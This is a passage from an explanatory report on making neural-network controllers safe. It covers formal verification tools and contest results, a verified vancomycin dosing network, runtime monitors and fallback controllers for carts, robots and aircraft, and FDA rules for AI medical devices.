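
Tools based on *bound propagation* do the same for large networks. They replace each undecided unit with straight lines above and below it, and carry the resulting expressions through the layers. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, automatically adjusts the slopes to tighten the bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases and tries again on each one, which is called *branch and bound*. Most tools also search for a counterexample by moving the input to push the output towards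 the forbidden set. If the specification had been y ≤ 0.4, such a search would soon find x = 0.5.

A *solver* treats the network as a set of equations and looks for an input that breaks the specification. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapted a standard method for linear equations and inequalities. For the tiny network, its solver would look for an x that makes y at least 0.6. It can temporarily ignore the link between a unit's sum and its output, so it might start with x = 1 and a second unit's output at 0, which gives y = 1. But that unit's sum is then 1, so its output should also be 1. Correcting the output lowers y to 0, and the solver has to adjust another value. If such repairs neither find a suitable x nor rule one out, the solver considers the unit's two cases separately, as in the proof by hand, and finds that neither allows y to reach 0.6.

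The worst-case solving time grows very quickly because each unit can be on or off, so each undecided unit can double the number of cases to check. With 300 undecided units, there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is *NP-complete*, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly. In practice, many units stay on or stay off for all allowed inputs, and a solver can ignore many others.

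Tools can also split the input ranges, which works best when there are few inputs. Splitting each of five inputs into ten ranges gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer can manage. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and splitting each one in half would give more than 10^900 boxes.

### From aircraft networks to an annual contest

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to verify properties of 45 prototype networks, each with 300 units, for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. These networks take in five measurements, including the aircraft's speed and the course of a nearby intruder, and advise whether to turn. The team proved, for instance, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away and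 never does when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

Since 2020, tool developers have compared their tools in an annual contest, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the main part of the 2025 round had 16 sets of problems and that α,β-CROWN won by solving 2,575 problems. The 2026 round had 24 sets with 3,373 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 (94%). It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182.

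Tools now check the ACAS Xu networks much faster than before. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. They found counterexamples in 47 of the problems, so some of these prototype networks break rules that researchers wrote for them.

The table shows the winner's results on some of the 2026 problems. A network's parameters are its weights and constants.

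| Network | Parameters | Property to check | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules about when to turn | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimate stays in range, or moves the right way as readings change | 62 of 62 |
| Camera for an indoor robot | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
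| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |

A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem for the largest network, though some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. It did worse on the transformers, which are related in design to large language models, even though the developers had cut down their layers to make them easier to verify. Proving properties of a whole modern language model is still far from possible, so designers have to put safeguards around it instead, as the next section explains.

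The 94% comes from problems that the entrants voted to include, so it doesn't estimate the chance that a pump maker could verify its own network. Almost a third of the total came from one set, in which classifiers with about 4,000 parameters sort sentences, some of them medical questions to a chatbot. Another program first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tool checks a box of numbers around rewordings of that sentence. The winner found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 cases, but these are points inside the box and may not correspond to any real sentence.

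### What a proof can say about a camera

Each of the pump's inputs has a specific meaning, so its makers can write rules that cover whole ranges of patients. The arm's makers cannot write such a rule for what a person looks like, but they can take one picture of a worker and prove that small changes to it do not alter the network's result. This property is called *local robustness*. If each pixel's brightness may change by up to ε, the tool must prove that the network still detects the worker in every picture within that range.

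The permitted changes are usually tiny. In the contest's robot-camera problems, the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by around a four-thousandth of a degree. A worker who crouches or puts on grey overalls changes the picture far more. Proofs for 3,000 pictures would therefore cover only those pictures and tiny changes to them.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but accuracy may suffer. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that sort small pictures into ten classes, each checked on 10,000 pictures. These figures are for two networks with the same design, trained for different amounts of change:

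| Change allowed per pixel | Correct on original pictures | Correct, with proof that the answer is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of the brightness range | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 3.1% of the brightness range | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The tool ran out of time on 6.6% of pictures in the first row and 1.3% in the second, so a better tool could raise the figures in the last column only slightly. The arm's camera has to detect 999 people in 1,000. On this evidence, local robustness proofs can expose a fragile network but cannot replace tests with workers in different clothes and postures.

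### When the proof tool is wrong

In the 2026 contest, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one result that the organisers counted as wrong. The worst had 955, and its developer attributes part of its poor performance to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The winner had one, and the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none in the main part of the contest. Researchers built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

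False proofs are harder to find than false counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network on them. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. ACT had ten wrong results on other problems. The transformer set's creators had removed cases in which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to reveal faulty tools. The score does not show whether the 200 proofs are a real advance or the result of a bug.

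To catch false proofs, the contest includes problems with known answers and problems with hidden counterexamples. A stronger safeguard would be a *proof certificate*, a record of the reasoning that a small independent program can check. The organisers describe requiring certificates as a longer-term goal.

Many verification tools reason about exact numbers, but computers round them. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. A proof with almost no margin may therefore fail to hold on the arm's own computer. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

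### Vancomycert, a verified dosing network

A proof about a network covers only one output at a time, but a patient receives many doses, and each adds to what remains of the earlier ones. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections that can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high and fail to cure the infection if it is too low.

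Their network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. Every 12 hours it computes a proposed dose from the patient's blood concentration of the drug, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The team trained it on simulated records of 50 patients over 24 days, in which a simple set of rules determined the doses.

Sirman and colleagues aimed to prove that the drug concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long treatment lasts. One established approach calculates every state the patient could be in after each dose, but each step adds some approximation error, so the results eventually become useless. They instead used Marabou, a solver in the tradition of Reluplex, to check one property of the network, and Rocq, a proof assistant, to prove that this property keeps the patient within the limit at all times.

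The division suits what each tool can do. According to slides from the Topos Institute on Vehicle, the specification language the team used, proving a network's properties in a proof assistant is infeasible because networks are huge and their individual parts have no meaning of their own. Marabou accepts only linear properties and cannot reason about unlimited time. Engineers write the specification once in Vehicle, which translates it for both tools. The specification also includes the conversion from clinical units to the scaled numbers the network receives, so the proof applies to real temperatures and weights.

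### Calculating the largest safe dose

The team's model treats the body as a single tank of volume V. A swallowed dose D enters the blood at a rate set by an absorption constant, kₐ, and leaves at a rate set by an elimination constant, kₑ. After t hours, the dose adds this much to the concentration:

C(D, t) = (D / V) · kₐ / (kₐ − kₑ) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

The concentration first rises as the body absorbs the drug, then falls. It peaks after ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ) hours.

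Suppose, for illustration, that kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour, the volume is 50 litres and the limit is 20 mg per litre. The peak comes after about 2.6 hours, when each milligram of the dose adds 0.0155 mg per litre. If the patient's blood already contains 12 mg per litre, the dose can add at most 8 mg per litre, so the largest safe dose is 8 / 0.0155, or about 517 mg.

The property that Marabou has to check is therefore

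current concentration + 0.0155 × proposed dose ≤ 20

for every concentration from 0 to 20, every temperature from 36.5 to 40 °C, every white cell count from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, every age from 18 to 89 and every weight from 50 to 100 kg. The model contains exponentials, but for a given patient they reduce to the single number 0.0155, which makes the property linear.

That number has endless decimals, so the team gives Marabou slightly high or low values for the exponentials, chosen so that errors can only make the check stricter. The rounding direction depends on whether kₐ or kₑ is larger. The paper's main text swaps the two cases, but the specification in its appendix gives them correctly.

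### Extending the guarantee to every later dose

The proof in Rocq uses *induction*. It shows that a statement holds for the first dose and that if the statement holds up to a given dose, it also holds after the next one.

The first dose is safe because the network has the property above, so the starting concentration plus the dose's peak stays within the limit. Suppose the patient has stayed within the limit up to a later dose. Doses are 12 hours apart and each peaks after 2.6 hours, so the earlier doses have all passed their peaks and what remains of them can only fall. The network's property guarantees that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak is within the limit, so the total stays within it until the next dose, when the same reasoning applies.

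In the example, the concentration falls to about 7 mg per litre 12 hours after the 517 mg dose. The rule then allows up to about 835 mg. The calculation is cautious because it adds the new peak to the old concentration as if none of the old drug left the body before the new peak. If the patient takes 517 mg at a concentration of 12 mg per litre, the peak in the model is about 18 mg per litre, not the calculated 20.

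Sirman and colleagues had to adjust the property near the limit of 20 mg per litre. At exactly the limit, the only safe dose is zero, but their network always outputs slightly more. Within 1% of the limit, the specification therefore requires only that the dose be below a tiny amount, and the proof treats such a dose as zero.

### What the dosing proof leaves out

A controller that never gives any drug would satisfy the safety property, but the patient would die of the infection. The arm that stops for anything within 5 metres has the same problem. Engineers could also require a minimum dose, for example at least 300 mg for a patient with a fever above 39 °C and less than 5 mg per litre of the drug in the blood. That rule is also linear, so Marabou could check it, but doctors would have to agree on the numbers. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients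 because they built it to demonstrate the method.

The guarantee also depends on the patient matching the model. If the true volume is 35 litres instead of 50, the same 517 mg adds 11.4 mg per litre at its peak, and the cautious sum is about 23. Even after subtracting the earlier drug that leaves the body in the meantime, the concentration reaches about 21, above the limit. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a volume of 50 litres. The team adjusted the volume to each simulated patient's age and weight when generating the training data, but used one fixed volume in the verified property because a volume that varied with the inputs would make the property non-linear.

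A hospital could run the check with the smallest plausible volume, because a dose that is safe in 35 litres is also safe in 50 if the other constants stay the same. But the largest dose at 12 mg per litre would drop from 517 to about 362 mg for everyone, which increases the risk of giving larger patients too little.

The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug. For serious infections, doctors usually give vancomycin into a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. Injection raises the concentration faster than swallowing does. In the same 50-litre model, injecting 517 mg all at once would add 10.3 mg per litre and bring the total to 22.3. Even if the dose were spread over an hour, the concentration would reach nearly 21. The same method should work with an equation for infusions, but the team would have to derive a new property and verify the network against it.

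A smaller gap is that the formula for the running total adds up only the controller's own doses and omits any drug that was in the blood before treatment began. The network does take this starting concentration into account when it chooses the first dose. In the example, about 3.6 of the original 12 mg per litre would still be in the blood 12 hours later. The gap looks easy to repair if the old drug is past its peak, because its concentration can then only fall and the induction still works.

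Rocq checks every step of the induction, but it accepts Marabou's result as an assumption because Vehicle does not pass on a certificate. A bug in Marabou or in the translation could therefore make the whole proof invalid without Rocq detecting it. Marabou did not enter VNN-COMP in 2025 or 2026, so those contests provide no evidence about how often its results are wrong.

Engineers could enforce this particular rule without relying on Marabou by adding a few lines of ordinary code that calculate (20 − current concentration) / 0.0155 and reduce any larger dose to that amount. The induction would then hold for any network, including one too large to verify, though it would still depend on the right volume and drug model. Checking the network itself is more useful when no such simple correction exists, as with the arm's camera, but engineers also find it hardest to write down what to prove in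 those cases.

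## Monitors and fallback controllers that act during operation

The few lines of code that cap the vancomycin dose are an example of a more general design, in which engineers add two simpler parts to a learned component they have not proved safe. A *runtime monitor* checks the system while it operates, and a *fallback controller* takes over when the monitor detects a problem. If engineers can prove that these two parts keep the system safe whatever the learned component does, they can make that component as large as they like and retrain it without repeating the proof.

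*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The design works the same way when the unproved controller is a neural network instead of a pilot.

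### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Take a hospital cart that drives itself along a corridor under the control of a neural network, with full braking as its fallback. Several times a second, the software goes through four steps:

1. The network proposes an action, such as continuing at 1.5 metres per second.
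2. The monitor calculates the position and speed this action would give the cart at the next check.
3. It checks whether the cart could still brake in time from there.
4. If so, the cart carries out the proposal. If not, it brakes.

The third step is the switching condition, which must trigger the switch while the fallback can still keep the system safe. Engineers call such a state *recoverable*. Checking only for a collision would not be enough, because a cart that is 1 metre from a wall and needs 1.6 metres to stop has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. To allow for movement between checks, designers often shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the system could move in one time step, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains.

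The safety proof is again by induction. The cart starts in a recoverable state. The monitor accepts a proposal only if it leads to another recoverable state, and otherwise the fallback keeps the cart in one. The proof does not require the fallback, which only brakes the cart, to do the network's job of delivering linen. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this point fundamental to Simplex.

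Engineers can work out the recoverable states in advance, which makes the check fast. For complex machines, this may be impossible or may rule out many states that are safe. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback at every step, but according to Hobbs and colleagues, longer predictions can be less accurate. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks each plan the fallback produces, so the fallback itself does not have to be proved safe. If a new plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed.

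Designers also have to decide when to return control to the network. If the network regains control as soon as the cart is recoverable, the cart may jerk between braking and accelerating. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the fallback in control for a minimum time.

### How early the cart must brake

Suppose the cart travels at v = 1.5 metres per second, takes t = 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at a = 1 metre per second squared. To stop before a stationary obstacle, it needs

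v·t + v²/(2a) = 0.45 + 1.125 ≈ 1.58 metres

A person may be walking towards the cart. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025), a study of camera-based safety for robot arms, explains how ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work near people, allows for this. If no sensor measures the person's walking speed and the person is more than half a metre away, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, the person covers another 2.88 metres in the 1.8 seconds the cart takes to stop. The specification also adds allowances for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

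| Assumption, each added to those above | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle, perfect sensors | 1.58 m |
| The obstacle is a person walking towards the cart | 4.46 m |
| The scanner may overstate the distance by 0.2 m | 4.66 m |
| The cart may be 10% faster than its speed sensor indicates | 5.18 m |

The 0.2-metre distance error adds only 0.2 metres. The speed error adds more than half a metre, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed and the person has longer to approach. Every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 0.31 metres at the original speed. Bricher and Müller measured the delay of a camera system by flashing a light bulb. The longest delays occurred when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice.

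The monitor can also use the formula to limit speed. If a corner hides everything more than 3 metres away, the cart must slow to just under 1 metre per second, even with an exact speed sensor. But the calculation assumes that the scanner detects the person and that the brakes work as specified. On a wet floor that halves the braking rate, the cart needs 2.7 metres instead of 1.58 to stop for a stationary obstacle.

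### Shields and control barrier functions

A *shield* replaces a single unsafe action and leaves the learned controller in charge. If the controller's next action would drive the robot forward into a bed, the shield might substitute a turn.

A *control barrier function* allows a gentler correction. Engineers define a safety margin h, which is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. For the cart, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. Every action must then satisfy

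dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but only slowly when little is left. Software then picks the permitted action closest to the one the network proposed.

With α at 1 per second and ignoring the reaction time, a cart approaching a wall at 1.5 metres per second may keep its speed until the margin falls to 1.5 metres. If it is still going that fast when the margin is 0.5 metres, it must brake at 0.67 metres per second squared or more, and at zero margin it must brake fully. Simplex would have let it continue at the same speed and then braked as hard as possible. The difficulty is finding a margin for which a permitted action always exists, which is easy for a cart with one brake but much harder for a walking robot.

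### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A distance is easy to monitor, but no similar measurement shows when a network has misread an X-ray. An *out-of-distribution detector* instead estimates how much an input differs from the training data, and triggers the fallback if the difference is too large. The simplest kind treats a low confidence score from the network as a warning.

In 2018, Liang, Li and Srikant tested detectors for unfamiliar pictures on a network trained to sort small pictures of animals and vehicles. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar pictures. A simple detector also accepted 34.7% of pictures from a different collection, while their improved version accepted 4.3%. If 100 of 10,000 pictures were unfamiliar, the improved detector would miss about 4 and raise about 495 false alarms, so roughly five in six of its alarms would be false.

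The detector's miss rate can be much higher when the change is subtle, such as when a worker wears different overalls. Because it detects unfamiliar images rather than errors, it may also flag an image the network handles correctly and let through an ordinary one the network gets wrong.

### Verified shielding for robots with foundation models

A *foundation model* is a large network trained on broad data, such as a language model, that developers adapt to many tasks. Robots increasingly use such models to follow spoken or written instructions, but the models are far too large for the proof tools described in the previous section. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides the robot's software into two parts. The foundation model takes the camera image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two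 layers of 32 units combines this list with safety sensor readings and selects the action.

The proof tool is used only on the small network. It searches for regions of sensor readings and list values where the network obeys the rules, such as one that forbids an indoor robot from driving forward when the laser scanner's middle rays detect something within 0.2 metres. Because the search covers every possible list, the result holds even if the foundation model completely misinterprets the scene. The network acts without a shield inside the certified regions, while elsewhere a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. This limits two drawbacks of ordinary shields, which can be slow and may choose replacements that serve the task badly.

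Corsi and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a simple two-dimensional task, an indoor wheeled robot with two foundation-model setups, and an outdoor four-legged robot.

| Test | Inputs certified | Success, without → with shield | Violations, without → with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple task | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
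| Indoor, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

The off-the-shelf model's performance fell by almost 12 percentage points after the shield replaced about 1 action in 90, although the paper describes the loss of performance as small. The share of certified inputs is also a poor guide to this loss, since the off-the-shelf model had a higher share than the custom one.

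On a real indoor robot, the collision rate was 27.8% without the shield and zero with it, over 18 runs. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases. This is encouraging, but after 18 runs without a collision, the true collision rate with the shield could still plausibly be about 15%.

The certificate is weaker than a full proof. In the simulations, the tool aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region breaks a rule. The rules also cover only what the safety sensors measure, so they cannot stop a robot from putting a glass too near the edge of a table. On the real robot, the software treats a missing laser reading as 3 metres of free space, which could be dangerous near glass or shiny surfaces that return no signal. The laser's 11 rays are 18 degrees apart, leaving gaps of about 6 centimetres at 0.2 metres, wide enough to miss a chair leg.

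The rules may also leave the robot with no allowed action. It can only turn left, turn right or drive forward, and obstacles close on both sides would rule out all three. A usable version would need a fourth action, such as stopping, and a check that the robot never reaches a place where every action is unsafe.

### Safety nets

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) defines a *safety net* more narrowly, as a list of a network's known mistakes stored with the right answers. The idea comes from aircraft collision avoidance, where a table gives the best advice for each situation. The table needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes. A neural network can replace most of the table but gets some entries wrong. Engineers therefore run the network on every entry and save its errors, with the right answers,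 in a smaller table. In flight, the software checks this error table first and uses the network only if it finds no match.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested this on two simplified open-source systems. HCAS advises pilots to turn, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
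| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size, in mebibytes | 4.76 | 222.83 |
| Share of the size taken up by the error table | 32% | 99.4% |

Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and the system needs only one answer per second. The combined system agrees with the original table in every situation checked, even if the network is poor, because a worse network only makes the error table longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of the European aviation regulator's proposed requirements for machine learning. One is a limit on errors outside the training data, which they say is met because they check every situation in the table.

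That claim holds only at the table's grid points, but real distances and angles fall between them, and the software rounds to the nearest point. An earlier version by other researchers used proofs to cover whole regions between points. Agreement with the table also does not show that the table's advice is good.

Comparing the test systems with the 4-gibibyte table exaggerates the memory savings, because both are much smaller than the real systems. The paper warns against treating its sizes as estimates for a real product. A plain table with one byte of advice per grid point would give the same answers and need only about 2 mebibytes for HCAS and 35 for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact error table would shrink VCAS to about 20 mebibytes. The method may well save memory in the full systems, but these tests do not show that.

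Safety nets also require a known right answer for every input, which rules them out for the robot arm's camera.

### Shared sensors and needless stops

The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the monitor and fallback must also run correctly. Keeping them simple makes them easier to prove correct, but a correct monitor with a faulty sensor can still approve a command that causes a collision. If the cart's network and monitor share a laser scanner, a dirty lens can make both miss an obstacle.

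Designers can give the monitor its own sensor, preferably of a different type, and add checks for missing or implausible readings. Auto GCAS does not start a manoeuvre if a system it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could cause it to fly the aircraft into the ground. Switching the monitor off is sensible when a pilot is awake to take over, but a driverless cart would have to slow down or stop.

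Cautious monitors can also stop a machine so often that it becomes useless. *Balancing safety and efficiency in large-scale HRC* notes that when a robot pauses for nearby workers, the delay is unpredictable, which makes the work hard to schedule. People may also disable the monitor. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and delayed the manoeuvre until after an alert pilot would have acted.

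*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces needless stops by giving the monitor some information from the learned component. The monitor, designed for a driverless car, uses laser readings and a conventional program that provably detects obstacles above a minimum height that depends on their distance. In simulation, the researchers made the learned component fail to detect a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. The car crashed in all 10 runs without a monitor and always stopped with one. When the obstacle was harmlessly in the next lane, the car finished only 1 of 10 runs with the plain monitor, but 7 with a monitor that also used the lane boundaries.

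The lane boundaries come from the learned component, so they can be wrong. If that component misses an obstacle and misplaces the lane, the plain monitor would still brake, but the improved one might not. Bansal and colleagues accept this risk because a car that misjudges its lane is already dangerous. They also assume that the sensors work and the obstacles are stationary. In a separate test, the monitor reported the obstacle to the driving software so that it could plan a way around. The car then finished 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its own lane.

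### When stopping treatment also harms

The cart can usually stop safely, but a medical treatment may have no equivalent safe state. Stopping the painkiller pump leaves the patient in pain, and stopping a ventilator or a drug that maintains blood pressure can kill within minutes.

Aircraft have a similar problem, since most cannot stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks that keep the aircraft flying in a safe circle instead. They also distinguish two kinds of fallback controller. The first handles an emergency and then hands back control, while the second takes over the whole task with lower performance. Medicine often needs the second kind. If the learned pump's monitor detects a problem, the pump could call a nurse and switch to a low standard rate that a doctor chose for that patient. That rate has to be safe until the nurse arrives, which may take much longer than a robot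 needs to brake.

The monitor also has to allow for a drug's delayed effects, much as the cart's monitor allows for braking distance. Suppose a patient's breathing rate is falling by 1 breath per minute every five minutes, and would keep falling at that pace for ten minutes after the pump stopped. To keep her from falling below 8 breaths per minute, the monitor must stop the pump when her rate reaches 10. If the sensor can read 1 too high, it must stop the pump at a reading of 11. But a patient may breathe that slowly just because she is asleep, and cutting her dose could wake her in pain.

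These numbers differ between patients, so a proof that the fallback is safe depends on a model of the patient, as the vancomycin proof did. For some patients, every dose that relieves the pain may also slow their breathing too much. No switching rule can then meet both requirements, so a doctor has to change the treatment or decide which harm to risk.

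## What regulators expect of AI medical devices

Before a hospital can buy the learned pump, the pump's maker has to convince a regulator that the evidence is good enough. In the US this is the FDA, and in the EU it is usually a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products before sale.

### Three routes to the US market

Most AI devices reach the US market through a *510(k)* submission, in which the maker shows that a moderate-risk device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Makers of low- or moderate-risk devices with no existing equivalent can file a *de novo* request. High-risk devices need *premarket approval*, which requires clinical evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, mostly in radiology,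 cardiology and neurology.

Equivalence to an older device is a relative standard. If the evidence for the older device was weak, a new one can match it and still leave doctors unsure how well either works.

Congress excluded several kinds of medical software from the definition of a device, so the FDA doesn't review them. These include administrative tools, patient records and software that advises health professionals who can review the basis of the advice. The pump would not be excluded, since it delivers the drug. The exclusion for advisory software assumes that professionals who can review advice will notice when it is wrong, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that they often don't.

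### The 2025 draft guidance

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit. According to the American Medical Association's *The states are stepping up on health AI regulation*, this was the first FDA guidance to recommend how companies should describe an AI device's intended use, validate its performance and communicate the results. The FDA plans to finalise the guidance in fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The table applies the draft's main recommendations to the pump.

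| Topic | What the pump's maker would submit |
|---|---|
| Data | Where the training and test records came from, how the maker kept them separate, and how well they represent US patients |
| Performance | Error rates with confidence intervals, overall and for groups defined by age, sex, race or severity of illness |
| Risk management | The hazards, including a nurse misreading the screen, and the measures that control them |
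| Labelling | What the network does, its inputs and outputs, its test results and its known limits |
| Monitoring | A plan for detecting and correcting worse performance in use, if the maker relies on monitoring to control a risk |

Breaking results down by group helps only if the groups are large enough. Suppose the maker tests the pump on 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have failing kidneys, and none of the 30 receives a dangerous dose. By the rule of three, the true rate of dangerous doses in that group could still be 10%. The maker could report the subgroup as recommended and still provide little evidence that the pump is safe for patients with failing kidneys. The guidance will not be binding even when final, so a maker may use other evidence that satisfies the law.

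### Change control plans

US device law suits products that stay largely the same after authorisation, because a significant change normally needs a new submission. It works badly for a neural network that its makers expect to retrain. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA review future changes in advance. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025.

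Suppose the pump's maker wants to retrain the network every six months as it collects more records from patients with kidney disease. Its plan would describe the permitted change, new weights with the same inputs and intended patients, and set a test on records the developers have not seen. About 20 of every 1,000 proposals on the kidney ward are now dangerous, and the plan might require no more than 10 after retraining, with no increase on the surgical ward. It would also assess side effects, such as lower doses that leave some patients in pain.

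If the retrained network passes, the maker can install it and update the labelling without asking the FDA again. If it fails, the old version stays in use. Offering the pump for children would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

If each version of an alarm is allowed to detect 1 percentage point fewer emergencies than the version before, five updates could all pass and together lower detection by 5 points. Setting a fixed minimum detection rate, or comparing each update with the version that the FDA authorised, prevents this.

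### The risk grid for generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, is harder to fit into this system. A patient can type anything into a chatbot, and the same question can get different answers. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's central concern, that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for conventional testing. The discussion paper is not guidance and changes no policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes.

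A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive in September that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices but no generative ones. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), however, points to UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025 that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The disagreement may be only about what counts as a generative device. According to the paper, UpDoc's model conducts the conversation on top of a fixed protocol, which is a version of the guarded approach described earlier.

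The FDA's proposed grid has two axes. One is how independently the software acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

- giving information without directing anyone, such as a score for future heart risk;
- directing an action, such as urging someone to seek emergency care;
- taking an action under a professional's supervision;
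- acting alone.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relies on it. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on this axis, while advice on adjusting insulin is high. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, even if the software acts equally independently.

One example is a chatbot for patients sent home after surgery with opioid tablets. A patient in pain asks whether she can take another tablet, and the chatbot tells her to take it now. This answer directs an action, which puts the chatbot in the second position on the first axis, and a wrong answer could stop her breathing, which puts it near the top of the second. Adding advice to talk to her doctor would not lower its position, because the FDA looks at what the output leads people to do. The agency is also considering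 whether to rate patient-facing software as riskier, since patients are less able to recognise a mistake. A conversation can also move from general facts about the drug to instructions.

A second device renews prescriptions for a mild skin cream without anyone checking them. This puts it at the far end of the first axis, but a wrong renewal would rarely cause more than skin irritation.

Risk on the grid rises from the corner where software only informs and mistakes are minor to the corner where it acts alone and mistakes are severe. The chatbot is higher on one axis and the renewal software on the other, so the grid does not show which of the two needs more evidence. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not specified what evidence each region of the grid requires, or how the regions relate to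 the existing classes of low, moderate and high risk.

The grid also leaves out how often the device is wrong. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid with ISO 14971, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Independence affects only part of that probability, the chance that an error reaches the patient before somebody stops it. It is only a rough guide to that chance, because a supervisor who catches 20% of errors counts the same as one who catches 80%.

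### Comments on the grid

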